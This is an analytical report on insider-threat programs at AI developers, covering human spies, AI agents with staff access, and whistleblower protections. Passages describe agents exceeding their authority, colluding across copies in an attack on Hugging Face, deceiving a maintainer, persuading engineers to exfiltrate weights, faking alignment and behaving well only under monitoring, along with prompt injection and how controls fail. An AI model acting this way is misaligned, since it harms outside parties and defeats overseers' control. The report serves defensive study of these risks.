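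Research on thefts supports taking special care when staff leave. In 2011 Michael Hanley and Joji Montelibano of Carnegie Mellon University reported that many insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. They proposed searching departing employees' email for large transfers to outside addresses in that period. An obvious reason for the pattern is that a person who has accepted a new job knows what would be useful there and will soon lose the chance to take it. But employers also examine departing staff more closely than others, so they may discover a larger share of these thefts than of thefts mid-career.

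Reviewing only the last 30 days of a departing employee's activity is too little for the most sensitive roles. Ding's main uploads from Google's network ended more than seven months before he resigned, so a search of his last month would have missed them. A longer search is practical if the company limits it to those roles. If 15 percent of 5,000 staff leave each year and each review takes four hours, reviewing everyone who leaves takes 3,000 hours. If a tenth of them held sensitive roles, reviewing those 75 people would take 300 hours, or 600 if analysts spent twice as long on each to go back a year or more.

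The exit interview should also remind people what they must keep confidential. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that debriefings are common in fields that handle sensitive information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that former employees may not realize what is proprietary, which suggests that the interviewer should name particular projects and techniques. A researcher can easily ignore the claim that everything she learned is secret, which is untrue because she may take her general skills anywhere. California voids most agreements not to join a competitor, so companies there have to rely on duties of confidentiality. The new employer can help by telling recruits not to bring files from their old jobs.

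### The dispute over foreign nationals

Many employees of American AI developers come from abroad. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that, as of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. China is the largest foreign source.

Mint reports that some Trump administration officials see the employment of Chinese nationals as a vulnerability and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. It also reports that Amy Kremer of the advocacy group Humans First has called foreign nationals' access to AI companies' information a national security threat. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was 90 percent sure that Chinese spies were already inside both companies, but NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* gives no evidence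 for the claim. Coxon wants mandatory background checks and perhaps hiring limits like those in aerospace.

There is a serious argument behind these demands. A government can threaten an employee's relatives if they live under its control, however loyal the employee is, and it can shelter someone who returns home with stolen files. But that is an argument about pressure on particular people, and nationality is a crude measure of it. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers are citizens of a rival state, and that each has a 0.3 percent chance of compromise in a year, three times the figure for the rest. The expected number of compromised people is

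300 × 0.003 + 700 × 0.001 = 1.6.

Replacing all 300 foreign citizens with people at ordinary risk lowers the expected number to 1.0. If the company keeps everyone but gives only 100 people access to the weights, in the same mix of nationalities, the expected number among those with access falls to 0.16. Excluding foreign citizens from that list would lower it to 0.10. The threefold risk is invented, and nobody has published a measurement that could replace it. Even so, most of the benefit comes from the shorter list.

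Exclusion also carries a security risk, because the people excluded can work for a rival. The Federation of American Scientists makes a related argument that a scientist denied a government research grant over affiliations still has the idea, and now has more reason to seek money abroad.

The Justice Department's China Initiative shows what can go wrong with an effort aimed at one country. The department began it in 2018 to counter economic espionage, but later brought many cases against academics over undisclosed ties to China. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review found that nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate was low partly because some defendants were abroad, where US courts couldn't reach them. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022, and the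 department ended the initiative a month later. Matthew Olsen, who led the department's national security division, said he had found no prejudice in prosecutors' decisions but that the program had created a harmful perception of bias. The initiative also prosecuted real espionage, such as Xu's.

Stricter screening carries a similar risk. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, which relays a 2024 Financial Times report, describes tighter screening at firms including Google and OpenAI, along with fears of growing xenophobia.

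US law limits how developers can screen staff by national origin or citizenship. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers from discriminating by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from rejecting citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, but it doesn't give workers on temporary visas the same protection. Both laws have exceptions for certain government security requirements, but not for a company's own security concerns. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had turned away refugees and people with asylum and wrongly cited export law as the reason. The department dropped the case in 2025 without a ruling on the allegations.

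Export law does apply to some foreign staff. It treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents, such as Alfozan, are exempt. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and required a license before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic suspended the models worldwide and cut off access for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the order on June 30, but it could issue another for any developer's next model.

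Just Security proposes screening foreign employees through technology control plans, which defense and semiconductor companies have used for decades to govern who may see controlled technology. Most foreign employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models, or test whether they can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also have their "substantive contacts" with certain countries reviewed, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with government agents. The few who could move a model's raw weights or disable its safeguards would be screened most closely, including a review of their finances.

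This is a better approach than a ban because it is based on a person's access and on ties that someone could exploit. A company should apply the same tiers to its American staff, who can also have debts, foreign business partners or a grievance. Nationality would still matter under the proposal. Chinese nationals have no equivalent of the license exceptions for citizens of partner countries, and their license applications for military technology face a presumption of denial. Just Security therefore expects companies to keep some of them out of weapons-related tests without changing their general access to models. A review of travel and contacts will also fall most heavily on people with family abroad, even if the company asks everyone the same questions.

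## AI agents that hold employee-level access

Background checks, counseling and exit interviews are designed for human insiders. Developers now also give access to AI agents, which write code, start experiments and search internal documents. The company can give an agent its own account, or an employee can run it under hers, which lets it open everything she can. Sharing her account is quicker because nobody has to work out what permissions the agent needs. But the logs then show the agent's actions under her name, and an agent she uses to fix one bug has all the access she has accumulated over several projects.

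The agents may run on models that nobody outside the company can use yet. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* cites developers' own documents to show that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch, and that Anthropic gave staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Some staff also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters.

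These self-reported dates don't show how much of the work agents do. The paper suggests better measures, such as the share of a company's software tasks that a model can complete, or the computing power used for experiments designed by models rather than people. Those figures would be self-reported too, and a company has to make debatable choices to produce them, such as how much human review a task can involve before it no longer counts as the model's work.

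A company also needs to know which models it is running. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies inventory every internal model and assess what each can access. The inventory would include small research models that never go through the tests for a public release. Researchers have deliberately trained some of these to misbehave in order to study the behavior. Such a model may be dangerous with an engineer's permissions, even if it is harmless on an isolated machine.

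### Faster searches for a human insider

Abdulrahman Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to secretly recording meetings at OpenAI. Prosecutors allege that he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a court filing that Reuters described in a report carried by NDTV. Antena 3 adds that he allegedly looked for information about a visit by Saudi officials on September 9, and afterward sought any "internal context" about the meeting, such as Slack messages.

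An employee could find the same information by reading, but much more slowly. If the relevant facts are scattered through 2,000 documents and messages, and each takes three minutes to read, the search takes 100 hours. An agent might do it in minutes. The employee also doesn't need to know where to look, whereas without an agent, not knowing this makes it harder for people who work on something else to find the information.

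An agent can also hide an employee's search for documents. An employee who opens 2,000 unfamiliar documents should set off an alert from behavior analytics. But if she asks an agent one question that requires reading them, and the log records only the question and answer, she appears to have opened none. The log therefore has to include every document the agent read on her behalf.

Permission checks on individual documents are not enough. An executive's travel dates, a room booking and a message about visitors may each be open to all staff for good reasons, but together they could reveal who will be in which room and when. A company can leave executives' calendars and visitor records out of the general search tool, though this makes arranging meetings somewhat less convenient.

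The internal tool's advantage in such a search comes more from its access than from its intelligence. According to the complaint described in L.A. Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026), the alleged questions about building a recorder went to a separate chatbot. A public chatbot can explain electronics, but it can't search a company's messages. *Risk Reporting* recommends comparing internal models with public ones on tests of biological, chemical and cyber skills. Those tests are relevant to an employee who wants to build a weapon, but they would not show that a mediocre model with access to every Slack channel could be very useful to a spy.

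Questions to an AI tool leave unusually clear evidence because they can show what someone wanted to know, which is harder to tell from a list of opened files. In this case, though, the questions seem to have been more useful to investigators afterward than as a warning.

### Agents misdirected by outsiders

An agent reads web pages, software documentation and incoming messages as part of its work. An outsider can put instructions in that material, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the employee who assigned the task. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The agent should treat the material as information and take instructions only from those authorized to give them, but this separation is hard to enforce because a language model receives both as text. Since the agent acts with valid credentials, the outsider can use its access without logging in.

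Even rare failures matter when a developer runs many agents. If 1,000 agents each read 1,000 outside documents a day, and one document in a million contains a harmful instruction that an agent follows, the developer can expect one such failure a day. That rate is invented, but agents can read far more documents in a day than a typical human workforce.

Better training may lower the failure rate, but a company can't count on reducing it to zero. It can limit the damage from a failure by separating permissions that are dangerous in combination. An agent that reads material from the internet should not also be able to open secret research and send data out. This applies the principle of least privilege to combinations of access. It is inconvenient because an agent that can read both a public software manual and the company's own code is more useful than one that can read only one of them.

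Outsiders can also take over an account that a person uses to direct agents, or gain access to the model itself. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026, on the day Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners, an unauthorized group reached the model through access that Anthropic had provided to a contractor. Access to a model does not by itself give an intruder a company's permissions, but if the same login also controls agents inside the company, the intruder gains control of those agents too.

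### Agents that exceed their authorization

An agent may also do something that nobody, inside or outside, told it to do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

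The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not determine until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A program that watches only employees could easily miss such an attack, since no employee intended it.

A smaller incident occurred later that month while the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used false identities, pressured the project's maintainer, and falsely reassured a user who asked questions. Nobody had prompted it to do this. People noticed, and the attempt failed. The institute has since built a test for this behavior with simulated internet access, and found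 a similar tendency to deceive in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Both incidents took place in tests of hacking ability, which encouraged the agents to look for ways in, so they don't show how often an agent would do the same while fixing ordinary code. But developers run these tests themselves, and both incidents affected people outside the test. The agents exceeded their authority to reach a goal, without needing any of the usual motives of a malicious insider, such as money or a grievance.

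### Whether an agent is an insider

Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that AI agents already meet the definition of insider risk. US government policy describes this risk as the danger that someone will use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly," to do harm. Apollo reduces this to two elements, authorized access and actions that cause damage. Neither element requires malice, so the argument doesn't depend on whether a model can have intentions. But most of the government's rules refer to "a person" or "personnel," so programs built on them may leave out AI models.

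Apollo Research was writing about classified government networks, but its argument applies at least as well to an AI developer, whose agents may have access to the code and data that produce the next model. As evidence that models can do damage, Apollo lists behavior researchers have observed in experiments, including sabotage, blackmail, secret attempts to gain more access and attempts by models to copy their own weights. It concedes that a model that behaves this way in an adversarial test won't necessarily do so in ordinary use.

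The argument about who belongs in the program is convincing. Apollo goes further and calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That claim is harder to accept because several measures that work on people have no effect on software.

| Measure | Does it work for an agent? | What the company has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | Give each agent its own account and name an employee who answers for it |
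| Least privilege | Yes, often more easily than for staff | End the permissions when the task ends |
| Logging | Yes | Record what the agent read and who assigned the task, as well as what it did |
| Revocation | Yes, if the company can find every copy | Stop all running copies and cancel any keys they could read |
| Background checks | No | Test the model before giving it access |
| Deterrence | No | Hold the responsible employee to account |
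| Loyalty | No | Restrict what the agent can do, however well it has behaved |

The insider threat measures that carry over from employees to agents are those that control access, and some work better on agents. An agent can start each task with access only to the files it needs, whereas an engineer would object to losing her permissions every evening and having to justify them again each morning. A company can also suspend an agent on weak evidence without damaging anyone's career, so false alarms do much less harm.

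Testing is a partial substitute for a background check. An employer can't put an applicant through the same temptation 3,000 times, but a developer can do that with a model. *Risk Reporting* calls for "honeypot" experiments, in which a model seems to have an unmonitored chance to act against the developer. Suppose that a model passes all 3,000 trials. If it really misbehaved in 0.1 percent of such situations, the chance of that clean result would be

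0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent.

The developer could then be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.1 percent. But if its agents face 100,000 such situations a week, a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 100 incidents a week. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as at work. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and researchers have found models that pretended to share their developer's aims.

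Deterrence fails with AI agents because they have no liberty or career to lose. An employee who knows that the company monitors access to the model weights may decide that stealing them isn't worth prison. If an agent reacts to monitoring at all, it may behave well only where it detects a monitor. The employee who runs the agent can still be deterred, which is a good reason to require a named person to be responsible for each agent.

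Unlike a group of employees, copies of a model also share any harmful tendencies. If each of 1,000 employees has an independent 0.1 percent chance of misusing access, one or two may well do so, but the chance that ten or more do is less than one in a million. If there is a 0.1 percent chance that a model has a harmful tendency, and the company runs 1,000 copies of it, there will most likely be no misuse, but if the model does have the tendency, hundreds of copies could misuse their access at once. In the Hugging Face attack, about 58 percent of the agents took part. An agent's sensitive actions should therefore not be approved by a second agent built on the same model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also warns of collusion between models when developers use AI to assess their internal models.

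*Risk Reporting* sorts evidence about both employees and models into means, motive and opportunity. It expects arguments that a model lacks the means to do harm to weaken as models improve, and arguments about motive to become the most important. But motive is the area where methods used for people transfer least well to models, so for now a developer has more reason to rely on limiting opportunity. The paper lists the relevant facts: whether a model can run commands and with what privileges, whether its code enters production without human review, and whether it can widen its own access. It recommends testing these limits with a model that has the same access as in real use, because a control that looks adequate on paper may fail.

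### An AI system that recruits an employee

Limiting an AI agent's permissions does little good if the agent can persuade an employee to use their own access on its behalf. Levy and colleagues wrote five hypothetical scenarios in which an AI system persuades someone to weaken control over AI. In one, it recruits a lead security engineer at a frontier developer to help it take model weights out of the company. Nobody has reported a real case.

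Eight researchers assessed the scenarios. Their average estimate was that access to a scheming AI system, rather than an honest one, would raise the chance of a harmful decision by roughly 20 to 30 percentage points. They disagreed widely, including on whether an emotional bond with an AI system, which plays a part in the security engineer's scenario, could be effective. Those who gave low estimates often assumed that monitoring would stop the attempt, while those who gave high ones tended to assume that monitoring had already failed. Eight opinions are too few to settle the matter, so the estimates are best treated as reasons to run experiments with people.

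Two-person authorization would still help, since the engineer couldn't move the weights alone. It would help much less if the engineer and the approver both consulted the same AI system about the request, because the system could mislead them both. Levy and colleagues recommend that transfers of weights and changes to sandboxes require approval that nobody can bypass, and suggest that companies consider preventing agents from contacting people on their own initiative. A developer could also ask staff to report an agent that presses them for wider access, as they would report a stranger who asks too many questions about their work.

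## Running the program and protecting people who report dangers

An employee who wants to report a pushy AI agent, a stranger's questions or a colleague's odd behavior needs to know whom to call, and someone then has to decide what to do. In most companies, no single department has all the records needed to decide well. An insider threat program makes one senior person responsible for bringing those records together.

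The head of the program needs enough authority to suspend a valued researcher's access, even outside working hours, and a direct line to the board in case the suspect is an executive. She works with a small group, usually an investigator, a personnel specialist and a lawyer. An AI developer should add a researcher, since only someone who trains models can say whether it is normal to copy an old checkpoint to a new cluster. The group should stay small because it handles accusations, most of which will turn out to be wrong.

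The group should set written thresholds for opening a case before it has any suspects. A company might decide that sending research code to a personal account always opens a case and that a late login alone never does. Without written thresholds, an investigator can easily excuse an upload by a popular manager and pursue the same upload by an unpopular critic.

A two-hour rehearsal can reveal gaps in the program. The group might suppose that the administrator of the logging system has resigned and that some machines have stopped sending logs. It may discover that nobody can reach the lawyer at night, or that only the administrator knows how to cancel the administrator's keys.

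### The government model

Much of this design comes from the US government. President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, the year after WikiLeaks began publishing classified files that Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, had copied from a military network. The order told agencies that use classified networks to set up insider threat programs. National minimum standards followed in November 2012. They require:

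- a senior official in charge of the program
- a central team, trained in privacy law as well as security, that combines and analyzes records from across the agency
- access for that team to the personnel, security and network records it needs
- monitoring of what people do on classified networks
- awareness training for cleared employees within 30 days of starting work, and every year afterward

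In 2016 the Defense Department extended similar rules to private contractors that hold clearances. Two general guides offer much the same advice to other employers. Carnegie Mellon's *Common Sense Guide*, which first appeared in 2005 and reached its seventh edition in 2022, draws on the university's collection of insider cases. CISA's main guide, from 2020, puts more weight on noticing people in trouble and helping them before they do harm.

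An AI developer can copy a government insider threat program's senior official, combined records and staff training almost unchanged, but not its legal setting. Government employees with clearances have agreed to investigations that no private employer could carry out, and they can tell from a document's markings whether it is secret. A researcher at an AI developer may not know whether a technique for training models counts as secret, so the company has to write its own categories of secret information before it can fairly punish anyone for mishandling it.

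The government also protects people who report wrongdoing, which companies can easily overlook when they copy its insider threat programs. Agencies have inspectors general, who take reports of wrongdoing and do not answer to the security office. Executive Order 13587 forbids insider threat programs from deterring or detecting disclosures that whistleblower law protects. If a company copies the monitoring but has no equivalent of an inspector general, its employees have nowhere safe to report a danger.

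### How guarded organizations fail

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan draw ten lessons from incidents at nuclear sites, military bases and other places that already had guards, vetting and rules. Most of the lessons concern the organization rather than its technology.

Organizations often wrongly assume that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere, or that somebody will act on warning signs. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Colleagues had heard him make alarming remarks, but his supervisors avoided an awkward conversation and still wrote favorable evaluations. An investigator who knew of his emails to a radical cleric read the praise in his personnel file, took it as evidence that nothing was wrong, and closed the inquiry without interviewing him.

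Bunn and Sagan also warn against assuming that staff follow the rules. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at Y-12, a US site that stores uranium for weapons. They set off alarms, but the guards had grown used to false ones, and a camera that might have shown the intruders was broken. The protesters were outsiders, but an insider would have benefited from the same lapses. Similar lapses at an AI developer include approving requests without reading them and keeping a "temporary" exception in place for a year.

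Organizations also tend to dismiss the danger of conspiracies. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her together in 1984, which is a reason not to treat two-person authorization as complete protection.

These lessons come from failures that Bunn and Sagan selected, so they can't show how often well-run sites made the same errors without harm. A later case supports the lesson about warning signs. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023 and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. An Air Force inquiry found that some of his superiors had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need and had failed to report it properly. The national minimum standards had been in place for a decade. A company should therefore run exercises that ask managers what they would do about a particular colleague's behavior, to find out whether they would report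 it.

### Hiring from intelligence agencies

Frontier AI companies have begun recruiting for counterintelligence roles. The research firm Revelio Labs describes this hiring as new for them, according to *Help wanted*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and about $500,000. OpenAI was advertising for a senior global security investigator with counterintelligence skills.

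*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that applicants using false identities had targeted it and that states and competitors could pressure people after they joined.

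Former intelligence officers hired as investigators know how foreign intelligence services approach people, and few engineers do. But they come from agencies where unapproved contact with outsiders is itself a warning sign, while some researchers at AI developers talk to outside safety groups as part of their job. The investigators need to learn what is normal at an AI developer, or they will treat ordinary research as suspicious.

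Hiring security staff does little to address the risk from executives. Aernout Reijmer, the former security chief of the chip-equipment maker ASML, gave Reuters an offhand estimate that about 90 percent of companies he knew ignored the risk of a spy ensnaring an executive. The recruiter Kathy Lavinder described the same weakness when she said, "Security teams don't have a veto." A board can give security teams something close to a veto by requiring the program's owner to report any case about an executive to independent directors.

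### One alert from start to finish

In the earlier example, a researcher's account opened 60 of another team's design documents one evening, and an hour later 200 megabytes left her laptop for an outside storage service. An analyst starts with triage, spending an hour or two looking for an innocent explanation. He shouldn't ask her manager whether she has been acting strangely, because the question alone could damage her reputation.

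If he finds no explanation and the facts meet a written threshold, he asks to open a case. Two people from different departments approve the request, preferably without seeing her name. They limit the case in writing, for example to her company laptop, those 60 documents and the past 30 days. These limits help keep an inquiry into one upload from turning into a search for anything she has ever done wrong. If the investigators want to read her messages or go back a year, they have to ask again and say why.

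The team preserves evidence before talking to the employee. It stops the automatic deletion of the relevant logs, copies the laptop's disk, records a hash of the copy, and notes who handled the evidence and when. An investigator who opens files on the original laptop can change the dates that would have shown what happened.

Then she should have a chance to answer. The investigators tell her which documents and transfer concern them, let her bring someone to the meeting, and give her a written record of it. She might explain that a colleague had asked her to review the designs and that her laptop automatically copies everything to a backup service. That would still be a breach, but it calls for changing the settings and perhaps some training. The team can check her explanation in minutes, whereas without it they might have spent weeks pursuing a theory about a competitor.

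Meanwhile, the company can restrict her access in proportion to the evidence.

| What the group knows | Restriction | Who decides, and when they look again |
|---|---|---|
| An alert, not yet checked | Block the one transfer | An analyst, the same day |
| An alert with no innocent explanation | Close the other project's documents to her | The group, within three days |
| Good evidence that she sent out sensitive material | Suspend her access to weights and secret projects, and give her other work | The program's owner, every week |
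| Strong evidence of deliberate theft, or a risk of immediate loss | Suspend all access on full pay | The owner and a lawyer, with an outside review before any dismissal |

Paid suspension lets a company protect its systems immediately from an employee under suspicion while it takes time to decide whether to fire her. Firing her requires stronger evidence than cutting off her access. A 10 percent chance that she is stealing model weights is enough to justify closing her account that night, but not enough to justify firing her.

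The lawyer decides whether to call the police, using criteria the company wrote in advance, such as a sign of foreign direction or evidence of deliberate copying for a competitor. The police can obtain bank records and search a home, which a company can't. Calling them early also keeps the company from spoiling their case by confronting a suspect too soon. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, who has pleaded not guilty, nine days after OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room.

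If a company of 5,000 gets 50 false alarms a month and triage explains nine out of ten, the insider threat group will still open about 60 cases a year on honest people. When it clears someone, the group should tell everyone who knows about the case that it is closed, restore that person's access, and delete the file after a fixed period unless a lawsuit requires the company to keep it. An analyst who later finds the file may treat the old mistake as a reason for new suspicion. The group can keep a count of cases by type and department to see whether it investigates some groups of staff more than others.

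### Legal limits on monitoring employees

US federal law gives private employers a lot of freedom to monitor their own systems. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally prohibits intercepting communications, but makes exceptions for people who have consented and for the company that provides the system. Employers therefore ask staff to accept monitoring in writing. New York requires employers to give new hires written notice of monitoring. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from using lie detectors, with a narrow exception for investigating a specific loss such as a theft.

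California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, has stricter rules. Its consumer privacy law has covered employees' data since 2023, so companies have to disclose what they collect and limit it to what their purpose requires. Recording a confidential conversation requires the consent of everyone in it. The state's Labor Code generally bars employers from asking to see personal social media, which it defines to include text messages. But employers may request material they reasonably believe is relevant to an investigation of misconduct, as long as they use it only for that.

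Federal labor law protects most employees below the rank of supervisor when they discuss pay and working conditions with each other. A detector for "disgruntled" messages could easily flag those conversations.

European law requires more justification. Under EU data protection rules, an employer needs a lawful basis for monitoring employees and must keep the monitoring proportionate. An employee's consent rarely counts as a lawful basis because she can't freely refuse. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. The Romanian courts had not properly checked whether the employer had warned him how extensive the monitoring would be, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method. A developer with offices in London, Dublin and San Francisco may find it simplest to apply the strictest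 of these rules everywhere.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In September 2026 OpenAI's security team called three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. About a week later the company fired all three in simultaneous meetings. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to October 1.

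The inquiry began with a leak to the news site The Information, which reported on September 1 that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Many models write out their steps in a "chain of thought," which researchers read for signs of misbehavior. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on why developers should keep this reasoning readable, and had argued inside OpenAI against designs that would hide it.

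Balesni said investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt worked at the nonprofit Redwood Research and had helped METR examine the logs of the Hugging Face attack. He denies giving confidential information to reporters.

OpenAI has given only general reasons for firing the three safety researchers. It said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they had made public. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. The company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct," according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over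 Signal chats*. It told the Journal that staff did not have approval to use Signal but that Signal was not the only reason for the firings.

The researchers call the reasons a pretext. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that the company said it had lost trust in him because of how he communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He told the Journal that he had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets before sharing it.

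Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, which leaves unclear what the problem was. If Wang did make that request, OpenAI also violated the principle of least privilege by not removing her access.

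All three deny leaking. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* summarizes a letter in which they said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes they mishandled, who received it, or which rule they broke. The Signal chats are not public either, and the disappearing messages may have left little to publish. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the three passed on secret designs, OpenAI punished critics, or its investigators misread ordinary safety work.

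OpenAI has some reason to keep quiet in public, because employment matters are usually private and describing the leaked secret might repeat the leak. That doesn't explain why it would withhold written reasons from the researchers, who already know whatever they sent. It might want to protect an informant or its position in a future lawsuit, but nobody can answer an accusation without details, even if it is true.

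The disappearing messages are weak evidence. Korbak called them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Suppose that investigators see a 5 percent chance that an employee is the leaker, and that 80 percent of leakers and 60 percent of honest staff use such messages. Finding them on a phone raises the chance to only

0.05 × 0.8 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 0.066, or 6.6 percent.

If only 10 percent of honest staff used them, it would rise to about 30 percent. A company can reasonably ban such messages for work, since it can't check afterward what information was sent out, but it should announce the ban before treating a violation as a sign of guilt.

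Motive can also mislead an investigator. A leak about a risky design seems to point to people who have criticized that design. Suppose that 500 people knew about it, that 20 had objected, and that each critic was five times as likely to leak as anyone else. The chance that the leaker was a critic is still only

20 × 5 ÷ (20 × 5 + 480) ≈ 0.17, or 17 percent.

OpenAI questioned other people as well, and it hasn't said how it chose them.

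The fired researchers wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. They have a stake in the dispute, and OpenAI answered that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety groups. The fear would still be understandable, because someone who sees a colleague fired for contact with an evaluator, and never learns what he did wrong, can't know whether she is making the same mistake. OpenAI had also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputed. He had earlier taken security concerns to the board.

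Representative Greg Casar responded to the dispute by saying he would send OpenAI a demand for transparency, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood staff assessed its safety systems from inside the company. That counts against the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end such work, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

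### Legal protection for people who report dangers

California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't unlawful. Whistleblower laws make some reasons unlawful, but most protect only reports of lawbreaking. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that this may leave people unprotected when they report AI dangers that are serious but legal. They cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

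| Law | Whom it covers | Protected subject | Protected recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and certain people inside the company |
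| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), the federal trade-secret immunity | Any individual, including contractors | A suspected violation of law | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence, or a court under seal |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, applicants and former staff | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Internal channels and authorities, and the public under certain conditions |
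| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security vulnerabilities, violations of law, and failures to respond to substantial dangers | Federal authorities, Congress and people inside the company |

SB 53 is the law that best fits frontier developers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must give covered staff an anonymous way to report inside the company, send monthly updates to those who use it, and brief officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her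 anyway. This helps employees because, as Sayidali and colleagues observe, they can rarely prove retaliation.

It is uncertain whether SB 53 would help the three researchers. The law may cover their jobs, and they say they raised concerns with executives and a board member. But they would have to tie those concerns to a specific and substantial danger, and a design that makes a model harder to monitor may or may not qualify. The law's list of recipients for protected disclosures does not include METR or Greenblatt.

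An engineer who believes her company is breaking the law can show a confidential document to a federal agency or her own lawyer without facing liability under trade-secret law. This immunity doesn't apply if she sends the document to a journalist or a research nonprofit, or if the danger it describes is legal. It also doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the document or stop the company from firing her. Employers that don't mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements lose the right to some damages if they later sue the employee.

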